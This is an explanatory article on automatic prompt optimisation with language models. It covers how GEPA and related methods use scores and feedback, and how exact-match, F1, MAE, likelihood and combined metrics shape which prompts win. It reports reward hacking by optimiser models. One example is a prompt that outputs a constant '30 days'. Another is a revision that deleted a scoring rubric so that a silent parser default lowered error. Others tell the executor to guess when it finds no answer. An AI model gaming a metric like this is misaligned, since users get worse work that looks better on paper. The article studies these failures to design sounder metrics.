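# Choosing feedback and metrics for automatic prompt optimisation with language models

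## How a prompt-revision loop uses scores and text

In automatic prompt optimisation, a program, instead of a person, searches for the wording of a language model's instructions. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) treats prompt design as a search problem in which an algorithm repeatedly evaluates candidate prompts and revises them based on the results. Since about 2022, language models have also done much of the revising, with one model reading how another performed and rewriting the other model's instructions.

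The instructions are usually in a system prompt, which a developer writes once and the model receives before each user's message. It states the task, the rules and the form the answer should take. The model's behaviour also depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, describe the weights as an opaque store of knowledge and the prompt as one that people can read and edit because it is in ordinary language.

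Revising the prompt has practical advantages over training the weights. Many developers can reach a model only through its owner's programming interface, and Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* that this may not provide the gradients that weight training relies on. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training weights against a score, also typically needs tens of thousands of rollouts to fit a new task, according to *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the prompt-revision method of that name. A rollout is one run of the model on one example, together with its score. On the paper's six benchmarks, GEPA beat reinforcement learning by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer rollouts, though it lost on one. Prompts are also easier to supervise. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight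 of the Task* that a team can compare versions and roll back a bad one, but that a small change of wording can have a large effect on behaviour.

A prompt-revision loop has two roles, which can be filled by the same model or by different ones. The executor performs the task under the current prompt, and the optimiser reads the results and writes the next version. Because the executor runs far more often, people tend to pick a cheap model for it and a strong one for the optimiser. Biddulph and Carroll used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, as the executor, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus in turn as the optimiser. According to *GEPA in depth*, a guide to the version of GEPA in the programming library DSPy, a medium-sized search for a program with two prompts and 100 examples takes about 1,740 scored runs and only 12 to 36 calls to the optimiser.

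### The notice-period example

Suppose a company wants to pull notice periods out of its contracts. The starting prompt asks for the notice period in a clause. For one clause, the expected answer stored with the example is "30 days", and the executor's output is "thirty days' written notice". A lawyer would accept that output, but a metric that gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else would score it 0.

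Agrawal and colleagues write the metric as μ. It takes an output y and the data m that the evaluator holds about the example, and returns a number between 0 and 1, so here μ(y, m) = 0. In the contract task m is just the expected answer. In other tasks it might be a grading rubric or a set of tests for a piece of code. The search looks for the prompt Π that maximises the expected score:

Π* = arg max E[ μ(Φ(x; Π), m) ], using at most B rollouts

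In this formula, x is the input (the clause), Φ is the system built around the executor, and E is the average over the population of tasks, including contracts that nobody has collected yet. Scores on the stored examples only estimate this average.

The optimiser needs more than a number, and for that GEPA has a feedback function, μ_f. It returns the same score with a text attached: μ_f(y, m) = (μ(y, m), text). The text can come from the scoring process itself, as when a compiler prints an error message before a program receives its zero, or from explanations that human graders wrote. For the notice period the score is 0 whatever the text, but the text could take any of these forms:

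| Feedback shown to the optimiser | What the optimiser can work out from it |
|---|---|
| "score 0" | Something is wrong. The period, the format or the reading of the clause could be at fault. |
| "score 0, expected 30 days" | The format is at fault, if the optimiser compares the two answers and draws that conclusion. It also now holds the answer to this example. |
| "right period, wrong format, give a number and a unit" | The fault and the remedy, without the answer. |

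Even with minimal feedback, the optimiser also receives the clause and the executor's output, from which a strong model might well infer that the format is the problem. It receives m only if whoever wrote μ_f copied m into the feedback text. When a developer supplies only a numerical metric, DSPy produces minimal feedback by default, consisting of the words "This trajectory got a score of" followed by the number.

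### One iteration of GEPA

Before the loop starts, GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) splits the training data into D_feedback, which the optimiser will learn from, and D_pareto, which serves as the validation set. It scores the starting prompt on every validation example and adds it to the pool of candidates as the first entry.

GEPA starts each iteration by choosing one candidate from the pool as the parent. It then draws a minibatch from D_feedback (three examples in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments) and runs the executor on it with the parent prompt. For each example, μ_f returns a score and a text. If a system contains several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for summarising the results, GEPA revises one per iteration, in rotation.

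The optimiser then receives the parent prompt, the inputs, the executor's outputs and reasoning, and the feedback, all inside a fixed set of instructions called the meta-prompt. These instructions are to infer a detailed description of the task, collect "niche and domain specific factual information" into the new prompt, and write down any strategy that seems to generalise. The revised prompt can be much longer than the original. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' systems, the starting prompt was a one-line request for a search query. The final prompt was a page long and included lessons about which documents a first search tends to miss. For the contracts, a sensible revision after the critique in the table's last row would be to add a single rule requiring the period to be given as a number and a unit.

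As a quick test, the executor then reruns the same three examples under the revised prompt, and GEPA discards the revision if the average score has not risen. With an exact-match metric, the average can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so GEPA keeps a revision only if it produces at least one more exact match than its parent. GEPA would discard a revision that only changed "thirty days' written notice" to "30 days' notice", because it would score 0 again even though the new answer is much closer to the correct one.

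If the revision passes, the executor runs it on the whole validation set and GEPA records a separate score for each example. The early test saves many rollouts when a revision fails. For HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, Agrawal and colleagues set aside 300 validation examples, so a rejected revision used six rollouts and an accepted one used 306.

GEPA uses those separate records to choose the next parent, rather than always revising the prompt with the best average. Agrawal and colleagues found that always revising the prompt with the best average tends to get the search stuck, because it finds one good prompt early and uses the rest of its budget without improving it. For each validation example, GEPA finds the best score so far and the candidates that reached it. From these candidates, it removes any that another dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every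 example and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier. GEPA draws the next parent from this frontier at random, with a probability proportional to the number of examples on which each candidate has or ties for the best score.

For example, a loop might score three prompts on four validation clauses by exact match. Prompt A gets clauses 1, 2 and 3 right, prompt B gets only clause 4, and prompt C gets clauses 1 and 2. A dominates C, so the loop drops C. A leads on three clauses and B on one, so the loop picks A as the next parent with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The loop keeps B, despite its lower average than C, because B handles a clause that the others get wrong (perhaps one that gives the period in calendar months) and its descendants may keep that ability.

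GEPA uses the frontier only to choose which candidates to revise. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reconstructs a small GEPA run with a DeepSeek model on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Two proposals failed the minibatch test and were discarded. Another passed and improved on some validation problems but not on average, so GEPA kept it as a possible parent but returned a different candidate.

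### The proposal step and the selection step

Feedback therefore enters the loop twice. In the proposal step, the optimiser reads it and writes a new prompt, and everything in μ_f can affect that prompt: the score, the expected answer, the tone of a critique and the choice of examples in the minibatch. The selection step, which covers the minibatch re-test and the validation run, uses only the scores. Agrawal and colleagues report that validation consumed most of GEPA's rollouts and that the validation scores served "solely for candidate selection". *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler loop that separates the steps in the same way. The optimiser sees wrong answers on the training examples and writes new variants, the loop chooses among them by validation accuracy, and a held-out test set, which influences neither step, is used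 once at the end.

A misleading critique may waste an iteration, but the resulting prompt still has to raise the score. For example, if the feedback on the notice-period clause called for full sentences, as a lawyer would write, the optimiser might add that instruction to the prompt, but the new prompt would fail the exact-match metric a few rollouts later. A mistake in the metric isn't caught this way, because nothing later in the loop overrules the score. If the metric marks a prompt's good outputs as wrong, the prompt will be rejected however good the critique was.

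Scores also affect what the optimiser reads, so their role overlaps with that of the text. By default, DSPy leaves examples with a perfect score out of the material for revision, to avoid changing behaviour that works. If a lenient metric gives full marks to a bad answer, the optimiser will see neither the answer nor any critique of it under this setting.

Older methods differ from GEPA mostly in what they feed into the proposal step. Zhou and colleagues' Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) had a model guess many instructions from a handful of inputs and outputs, and kept those that scored best. OPRO, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, showed the optimiser earlier prompts with their accuracies, plus a few sample tasks, and asked for a better prompt. In one such list, printed in *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), "The answer is" scores 51 and "Let's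 solve the problem" scores 72, which shows the optimiser which phrase did better but gives little indication of why. ProTeGi, which Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) describe in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced critiques. A model looks at a few errors at a time and describes what in the prompt could have caused them, a further call edits the prompt to fix those flaws, and the method uses a metric to choose which edits to keep. Pryzant and colleagues called the critiques gradients, after the quantities used to adjust weights in training. TextGrad, from Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), extended the analogy to chains of several model calls by turning criticism of the final output into criticism of each earlier step. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) rejects the comparison. DSPy's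 first optimisers, which Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) describe in *DSPy*, instead ran a program on training inputs and added the runs that satisfied the metric to the prompt as worked examples. MIPRO, by Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), added instructions drafted by a model and used a statistical model of the scores to find the best combination of instructions and examples. GEPA combined written feedback with selection by per-example scores, and DSPy now includes it.

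### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that the loop optimises, and the true reward is the quality that the score is meant to measure. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without serving the task. Biddulph and Carroll define it more narrowly, requiring that the true reward also fall. Wahi stresses that the true reward is an idealisation. In practice, a team can only approximate it, for instance with independently written tests or expert review.

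In the contract task, the score can rise while the quality of the answers falls. Suppose seven of ten validation clauses have a notice period of 30 days, and the executor reads all ten correctly but writes every period out in words. The exact-match score is 0, even though every answer is correct. If the optimiser then proposes a prompt instructing the executor to answer "30 days" every time, the score rises to 0.7 and the selection step keeps the new prompt, even though the executor now gets three clauses wrong that it used to read correctly.

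## Choosing the scoring rule: exact match, partial credit and combined scores

The prompt that answers "30 days" to every clause scores highest because exact match gives no credit for a correct period written in words. A developer could instead have the scorer convert number words to digits before comparing, give partial credit for near misses, or score the period and its format separately. These rules would select different prompts, and some would still select the one that always answers "30 days".

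### Exact match and token overlap

For N examples with outputs ŷ and expected answers y, exact match (EM) is the share of outputs that equal the expected answer:

EM = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

The term 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Overlap metrics compare the words, or tokens, of the two texts. If A is the set of tokens in the output and B the set in the expected answer, then:

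precision = |A ∩ B| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ B| / |B|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Jaccard overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Precision is the share of the output that belongs to the expected answer, and recall is the share of the expected answer that the output contains. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. Jaccard overlap divides the shared tokens by all the different tokens in the two texts. With "30 days" as the expected answer, and ignoring punctuation, four possible outputs score as follows:

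| Output | EM | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "30 days' notice" | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| "60 days" (wrong) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| "thirty days' written notice" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

If the expected answer is "30 days", a prompt revision that changes the executor's answer from "thirty days' written notice" to "30 days' notice" raises F1 from 0.33 to 0.80. GEPA would therefore keep a revision that it discards under exact match. But the wrong answer "60 days" scores 0.50, higher than the correct "thirty days' written notice", because F1 weights every token equally and "days" is half of the expected answer.

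Exact match favours prompts that specify the format of the stored answers. Precision alone favours very short outputs (the single word "days" would score 1), and recall alone favours copying out the whole clause. F1 discourages both, though it still favours brevity when the expected answers are short. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, compared six optimisers and printed some of the prompts they produced. For HotpotQA, which they scored by token F1, their own optimiser's prompt includes the warning that "any extra words in your reply cost points" and an instruction to give the shortest verbatim span that answers the question. It scored 69% on the test set, against about 50% for the starting prompt. The task description had probably explained the scoring, since prompts from three methods mention it. The same prompt includes an instruction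 to guess if the executor finds no answer. Neither exact match nor F1 gives any credit for admitting that an answer is missing, so guessing cannot lower the score.

On CollIE, a benchmark of writing under exact constraints such as "the fourth word must be *appealing*", an all-or-nothing score led to a prompt that puts the constraints ahead of grammar. An output scores 1 only if it meets every constraint. Partway through one run, the prompt included a rule to write grammatical sentences and not force required words into positions that break the grammar. The next version dropped that rule, put the constraints first, and gave "The new design appealing is..." as an example to follow. Its score rose from 73.9% to 78.3%, which is one more success in 23 examples, and the loop kept it. The final prompt still puts the constraints first, and it scored 76.5% on the test set, compared with 68.3% for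 the starting prompt. It is a better prompt for meeting the constraints, but if readable English also matters, the metric should measure that too.

### Overlap thresholds and numeric errors

A scorer can turn partial overlap back into a pass or fail with a threshold. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes what happened with such a rule in production. The field report covers prompt-optimisation loops that ran over several months on ten suites of test cases, nine for legal and commercial documents and one for code quality. Each suite has between 9 and 100 cases, mostly fewer than 20, and the pass rates come from single runs of one family of models. Rerunning an unchanged suite typically changed the result by at most one case. A report like this can establish that a failure happens, but it gives little idea of how often.

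In the compliance suites, the executor had to quote the part of a clause that broke a policy. The quotation passed if its Jaccard overlap with a human reviewer's quotation was at least 0.50. Executors often quoted only the operative sentence or shortened a long provision with an ellipsis, as human reviewers do, and the scorer failed those quotations.

Suppose the reference is 40 tokens long, all different, and the executor correctly quotes the 18 that matter. The overlap is 18/40 = 0.45, so the answer fails. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.45 and its F1 is 2 × 0.45 / 1.45 = 0.62. If it also quoted two tokens of boilerplate from the reference, the overlap would be 20/40 = 0.50 and it would pass. An answer that quoted the whole reference plus 40 irrelevant tokens would also pass, since 40/80 = 0.50. Optimising this score can therefore favour adding "quote generously" to the prompt. A better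 rule might mark the operative words in the reference, require the output to contain them, and cap the output's length.

For ratings, the usual measure is mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the rating given and the reference rating:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

A lower mean absolute error (MAE) is better. On a five-point scale, 1 − MAE/4 converts it to a score between 0 and 1. MAE gives partial credit for near misses and exact match does not, so the two can rank prompts differently. In one round of Wahi's code-quality work, exact agreement fell from 46.3% to 44.4%, a difference of one repository out of 54, while MAE improved from 0.67 to 0.65.

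MAE also favours prompts that keep ratings near the middle of the scale. If the reference ratings are 2, 3, 3 and 4, an executor that always answers 3 has an MAE of 0.5. An executor that answers 3, 4, 4 and 5 has an MAE of 1, although it puts the four items in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether two sets of ratings agree on the order, would be perfect for the second executor and undefined for the first. If a team needs the ratings to distinguish good work from bad, it should check the correlation as well as the MAE.

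### When partial credit changes the winner

Suppose prompt A gets 60% of the examples exactly right and the rest completely wrong, while prompt B gets 50% exactly right and the rest half right. On exact match, A scores higher, 0.60 to 0.50. On a graded metric that gives 0.5 for a half-right answer, A still scores 0.60 but B scores 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Which prompt is better depends on how the answers are used. B is better if a half-right answer is worth more than 0.2 of a right one. If a lawyer has to redo every answer that isn't exact, a half-right answer is worth nothing and A is better, but B is probably better if the lawyer can correct a half-right answer in a few seconds. The developer has to choose this value under any scoring rule, and choosing exact match implicitly sets it to 0.

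Partial credit can also go to wrong answers. In the ten-clause example, seven clauses have a notice period of 30 days. If the other three also state their periods in days, an executor that reads every clause correctly but writes "thirty days" or "sixty days" gets an F1 of 0.50 on each. One that always answers "30 days" gets 1 on seven clauses and 0.50 on three, an average of 0.85. F1 narrows the gap from 0.70 under exact match to 0.35, but the useless prompt still scores higher.

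Scoring the period and the format separately doesn't necessarily help either. With a weight of 0.7 on the correct period and 0.3 on the format, the careful reader scores 0.70 and the constant answer scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.79. The careful reader scores higher only if the period carries more than about 77% of the weight. Converting both texts to a number of days before comparing them works better here than partial credit, because a correct period then counts as correct even when it is written differently. The careful reader then scores 1.0 and the constant answer 0.7.

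### Why three right-or-wrong scores decide so little

GEPA's three-example test, which a revision passes only by scoring higher than its parent, is weak when every score is 0 or 1. Suppose the parent prompt is right 60% of the time and treat all outcomes as independent. The number of successes in three tries is then 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.064, 0.288, 0.432 and 0.216. For a revision that is no better, the chance of a tie is the sum of the squares of these numbers, 0.32. The revision scores higher in half of the remaining cases, or 34% of the time. The same calculation for a revision that is right 70% of the time gives the second row:

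| True accuracy of the revision (parent: 60%) | Scores higher | Ties | Scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 70% | 44% | 32% | 24% |

GEPA would thus discard more than half of the real ten-point improvements and send a third of the worthless revisions on to a full validation run. If it also accepted ties, it would keep 76% of the real improvements, but also 66% of the worthless revisions.

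A larger minibatch solves only part of the problem. With 30 examples, a revision that is right 70% of the time beats its parent in about 75% of tests. But ties become rare, so a revision that is no better than its parent also passes about 45% of the time. Rejecting such revisions requires a minimum improvement as well as more examples. *HERO* (2026) describes a method for program-writing tasks that first compares four candidates with the current prompt on the same 50 examples, and accepts the best only if its estimated improvement exceeds 0.01. This margin is small because one extra success in 50 adds 0.02 to a plain average.

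Using the same examples for both prompts breaks the assumption of independence, usually for the better. Liu and colleagues give the variance of the difference between two prompts' scores on one example as

v = σ_c² + σ_p² − 2γ

where σ_c and σ_p are the standard deviations of the candidate's and the parent's scores, and γ is their covariance. If both prompts find the same examples hard, γ is positive and the comparison is less noisy than the table suggests. Take a revision that fixes one clause in ten and breaks none, with an executor that always gives the same output for the same prompt. The revision can never score lower than its parent. But it scores higher only if at least one of the three clauses is among those it fixes, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

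The executor's output varies between runs of the same prompt because most models choose their words partly at random. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports two evaluations of one prompt on 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The executor solved four problems in one evaluation and three in the other. In a run by Liu and colleagues, the optimiser proposed the current prompt again, word for word. The prompt had scored 76.6% the first time and now scored 82.0% on the same examples, so the loop accepted it as an improvement. On the test set it scored 78.3%, against 77.4% for the starting prompt.

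Graded metrics can reduce this noise. The standard error of an average over n examples is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual scores. For a 0/1 score at 60% accuracy, σ is 0.49, so an average over three examples has a standard error of 0.28. Liu and colleagues measured an average σ of 0.48 on a multiple-choice benchmark with 0/1 scores and 0.23 on a task that averages up to 20 separate checks per output. A standard error of 0.10 requires (σ/0.10)² examples, about 23 for the first task and 5 for the second. Their optimiser estimates σ from 16 runs of the starting prompt and sets the number of examples by this formula, within limits of 10 and 30. With 250 rollouts and two candidates per round, comparing prompts on 10 examples allows 11 rounds of revision, and comparing them on 25 allows four.

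How well a metric separates a good prompt from a bad one depends on the gap between their scores relative to the spread, σ. If a graded metric scores nearly every output between 0.7 and 0.8, σ is small, but so is the gap.

### Scoring the likelihood of the expected answer

Some methods get a finer score without comparing outputs at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PMPO*, score a prompt by how probable the expected answer is under it. The executor reads the prompt, the input and the expected answer in one pass and generates nothing. The method then adds up how surprising each token of the expected answer was, a quantity known as the cross-entropy loss:

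L(x, y, Π) = − Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, Π)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the expected answer, x the input and Π the prompt. A lower loss means a more probable answer. Suppose the executor answers "thirty days" under two different prompts, but the probability of the expected answer, "30 days", is 0.05 under the first and 0.30 under the second. Both prompts score 0 on exact match, while the loss falls from 3.0 to 1.2. The search can therefore detect an improvement before the output changes.

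PMPO also uses the loss to find which parts of a prompt matter. A model marks up to five passages that could stand alone, and the method masks each in turn. A passage counts as helpful if masking it raises the loss and harmful if masking it lowers the loss. The model then analyses the three examples with the highest loss and writes four revisions of the prompt for each. The search keeps the best revision if it lowers the loss over the whole dataset. When the data pair a better output with a worse one instead of giving one expected answer, the method uses a loss that falls as the better output becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

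On 23 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, Zhao and colleagues report an average accuracy of 80.6% with Qwen2.5-14B, against 78.0% for the next best method. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the lead was only 94.0% to 93.9%. Removing the masking, the focus on difficult examples and the preference loss, one after another, lowered the BIG-Bench Hard average to 76.7%. None of these tests replaced the likelihood score with plain accuracy while keeping the rest of the search the same, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the score.

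A likelihood score measures the probability of one wording. If "thirty days" becomes more probable at the expense of "30 days", the loss rises even though the answer is still correct. The formula also sums over tokens without dividing by their number, so examples with long expected answers count for more. For the mathematics tasks, Zhao and colleagues used complete worked solutions as the expected outputs, so the score also rewards reasoning that resembles the reference solution. The method needs the probabilities of text that the model didn't write, which most commercial APIs don't provide. Zhao and colleagues got round this by optimising the prompt on an open model and then using it on three closed ones. Accuracy rose for all three on the one task they tried. They also warn that the method overfits when it has very few examples, such as one.

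### The parser and its error handling

Before a scorer can apply any of these formulas, it has to find the answer in the executor's output. For HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues took the text after the last "Answer:" label or, if there was none, the last line of the reply. How the scorer handles output it can't parse is also part of the metric, even if nobody thought of it as scoring.

The clearest case comes from an early prototype in Wahi's report. The executor rated code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as robustness, and the loop tried to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The optimiser then proposed a prompt that replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without the rubric, the executor wrote loose prose that had none of the fields the parser expected. The parser caught the errors and, without reporting them, recorded a 3 for every quality. The original executor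 had given a mix of 4s and 5s, and a flat 3 was closer to the reference ratings on average, so the mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the selection step promoted the new prompt. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the problem, although the paper also lists the incident among the rejections by its automatic checks.

This was possible because MAE favours middling answers, but the default value for unreadable ratings triggered it. If the parser had recorded the largest possible error, 4, for each unreadable rating, the gutted prompt would have had an MAE of 4 and been rejected. In general, an unreadable output should get the worst score on the scale, and the share of unreadable outputs should appear next to the average. Leaving them out of the average can also inflate the score. If the executor answers six of ten clauses correctly and produces unreadable text for the other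 four, the score is 0.6 if the failures count as zero and 1.0 if they are left out.

Failures unrelated to the prompt, such as network errors, shouldn't count against it. Liu and colleagues retried the failed calls. They also recorded a test result only if at least 95% of the examples had received a score, because a failed call would otherwise have dropped its example from the average unnoticed.

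The opposite mistake can eliminate a good prompt. In another of Wahi's incidents, a revision asked for a "list of findings" where the earlier prompt had asked for a single structured object. The executor returned a list with correct classifications, but the scoring script expected an object and crashed. Depending on how the surrounding program handled the crash, either the whole run stopped or the prompt scored 0% and the loop discarded it. Wahi's system now applies each revision provisionally and rejects it before running any rollouts if the prompt no longer parses or no longer asks for the same output structure. A developer can similarly test the scorer before the search starts by giving it a correct answer, a wrong one, an empty string and a correct answer in the wrong structure.

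Faulty scoring doesn't always do this much damage. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* reports that using a deliberately incorrect evaluation function usually did not hurt final accuracy, whereas leaving it out sometimes did. This may be because a strong optimiser can work out much of the task from the inputs alone. The kind of error probably matters too. An error that no prompt can exploit mostly adds noise, but the error in Wahi's parser gave the best score to a prompt that had stopped doing the task.

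### Weighted sums, hard constraints and separate scores

Many tasks have more than one goal. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum of K criteria, with weights that add up to 1:

μ = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Suppose the company also wants the executor to keep the parties' names out of its answers. Prompt P is right about 90% of the clauses but leaks a name in 20% of its answers. Prompt Q is right about 80% and never leaks one. If leaks are equally common in right and wrong answers, the usual ways of combining the two goals give these results:

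| Rule | Prompt P | Prompt Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.7 accuracy and 0.3 confidentiality | 0.87 | 0.86 | P |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.85 | 0.90 | Q |
| Hard constraint: an answer with a leak scores 0 | 0.72 | 0.80 | Q |
| Separate scores (accuracy, confidentiality) | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.80, 1.00 | Neither dominates |

With weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for confidentiality, one more correct answer makes up for more than two leaks. If the company would never accept leaks in exchange for correct answers, it shouldn't use a weighted sum for confidentiality, whatever the weights. A hard constraint rules out that trade, but early in a search, when almost every output breaks the rule, almost every score is 0 and the scores can't distinguish a prompt that nearly works from one that doesn't. With separate scores, nobody has to set the trade-off in advance. The search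 can keep a Pareto frontier of prompts that do well on different scores, though somebody still has to pick one in the end.

Agrawal and colleagues combined two of these approaches on PUPA, a benchmark in which a trusted model rewrites a user's question before an outside model sees it. The metric combines answer quality and leakage of personal information into one score, while the feedback text lists the two parts separately for the optimiser. The optimised prompts address both goals; one includes instructions for the executor to replace names, dates and places with general descriptions, but to avoid requests so generic that the answer becomes less relevant. GEPA's frontier uses only the aggregate score, so the trade-off between the two goals is fixed before selection begins.

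An average can also hide a trade-off between the accuracies it combines. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested 36 prompts on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments. The main metric was balanced accuracy on the group of comments where it was lowest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on toxic comments and the accuracy on harmless ones. None of the prompts differed detectably from the starting prompt on this metric. On a metric that ignores the groups and takes the worse of the two accuracies, 14 prompts were detectably better than the starting prompt and 17 were detectably worse. The prompts had changed the balance between catching toxic comments and letting harmless ones through.

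Having several goals can affect the proposal step as well as the score. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) optimised prompts for an executor that rates news summaries from 1 to 5 on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. In their adaptation of TextGrad, one model criticised the ratings, a second turned the criticism into suggested edits, and a third rewrote the instructions. They varied which steps handled the four criteria separately and which handled them together. They measured success by Spearman correlation with human ratings, averaged over three runs for each setting.

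With models from the Qwen3 family, the search failed to improve on the starting instruction, "Rate from 1 to 5", in six of the ten settings. The largest gain, from 0.274 to 0.305, came from optimising and running a separate prompt for each criterion. The suggested edits became vaguer when one call had to cover all four criteria. Another model rated how closely each set of edits focused on a single criterion, and the average fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10 when the criteria were combined.

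Instructions that work well separately may not work well together in one prompt. When Darshan and Divekar combined the best instruction for each of the four criteria, the correlation fell from 0.305 to 0.220, below the 0.284 of the generic starting prompt. They suspect that the instructions' uneven lengths caused the drop, since the one for fluency had grown to about 800 tokens while the one for relevance still had about four.

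The evidence that vague suggestions caused the poor results is weaker. With Qwen3 and a check that rejected any prompt that raised MAE, handling everything together gained 0.012, while handling everything separately within a shared prompt gained nothing. When Darshan and Divekar repeated the experiment with stronger DeepSeek models, the edits lost focus again, but every setting improved. Separate prompts again gained the most, with correlation rising from 0.287 to 0.403, but the shared prompts started at about 0.38 and ended between 0.409 and 0.429. The best shared prompt came from criticising each criterion separately and then rewriting all the instructions in one call, although with three runs per setting, the differences among the shared prompts are too small to rank them. Using a separate prompt for each criterion avoids interference between instructions, but it needs four executor calls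 per summary and, with the stronger models, ended with a lower correlation than the shared prompts.

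## Multiple-choice answers, free-form answers and model judges

The notice-period task is hard to score because the executor can write a correct answer in many ways. The company could instead list four possible periods and ask for the letter of the correct one. Exact match would then be fair, because there is only one way to write each answer. But some correct letters would be lucky guesses, and a wrong letter would give the optimiser very little information. Free-form answers mostly avoid these problems, but they need either a matcher that accepts different wordings or a judge, which is a language model that scores outputs.

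### Guessing in multiple-choice scores

The simplest model of a multiple-choice test assumes that the executor either knows an answer or picks one of the m options at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, its expected accuracy a is

a = k + (1 − k)/m

Solving for k gives

k = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With four options, an executor that guesses at random scores 25%, so an accuracy of 70% means that it answers (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 60% of the questions correctly without guessing. On yes/no questions, the same accuracy would correspond to only 40%.

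This correction doesn't change the ranking of two prompts, since k always rises with a. But guessing makes real improvements harder to detect. With four options, a revision that raises k by 10 points raises accuracy by only 7.5. The number of examples needed to detect an improvement Δ is proportional to σ²/Δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. At k = 60%, multiple choice therefore needs about 1.6 times as many examples as a free-form test with perfect scoring, and at k = 20% about 2.7 times as many.

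Guessing also lets more useless revisions through GEPA's three-example test. Suppose the executor cannot work out any of the three answers under either the old prompt or the new one, and guesses independently each time. The new prompt will score higher 31% of the time, and GEPA will send it to a full validation run. With free-form answers, both prompts would normally score 0 and GEPA would discard the revision.

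The options contain clues, so real executors don't guess at random. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with four options, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and where random guessing would score 10%. An executor that could use all of these clues and scored 70% on MMLU-Pro could answer only about 49% of the questions without guessing, not the 67% that the formula gives for random guessing. The same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without the training, so an ordinary executor probably uses only some of the clues. A prompt search could make it use more of them, for instance by adding an instruction to pick the odd one out when in doubt.

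Answer options can also lower scores. *STEER-ME* (2025), a study of microeconomic reasoning, gave models the same problems with and without options. Most scores were higher with options, and guessing explained most of the gap on profit-maximisation problems. But in some cases free text scored higher. In those cases, GPT-4o chose an option at least 10% away from the correct value for 78% of the problems it had solved in free text. The model could apparently do the economics but failed to match its result to the listed options.

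### The information in a revealed option

When a model picks a wrong answer from four options, three possible answers remain. Giving the optimiser the correct letter therefore provides at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information, which is less than the answers to two yes/no questions can provide. It provides less if the optimiser could already rule out one of the three. With ten options, the limit is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits.

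A multiple-choice answer gives the optimiser information about only one question, and none about the executor's reasoning. Suppose a question asks for the notice period in a contract clause, with the options A (30 days), B (60 days), C (90 days) and D (six months), and the executor chooses C when the correct answer is A. It may have misread the clause, confused the notice period with a payment deadline, or worked out 30 days and then written the wrong letter. Each mistake needs a different change to the prompt. The letter doesn't show which one occurred, though the executor's written reasoning may, and a strong optimiser may know enough about contracts to guess.

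A correct letter can also hide bad reasoning. On MMLU, the scorer in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* reads only the letter after an "Answer:" label, so an executor that reasons badly but picks the right option gets a perfect score. DSPy leaves out perfect scores by default, so it would never show the optimiser the faulty reasoning.

A free-form reference answer contains more information than a multiple-choice one. For example, "30 days" shows the content, the expected length and the format, which is a numeral followed by a unit. A reference quotation from a contract shows where a reviewer thinks the relevant passage starts and ends. Free-form references also contain incidental wording, which the optimiser can't always distinguish from requirements.

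### Matchers and judges for free-form answers

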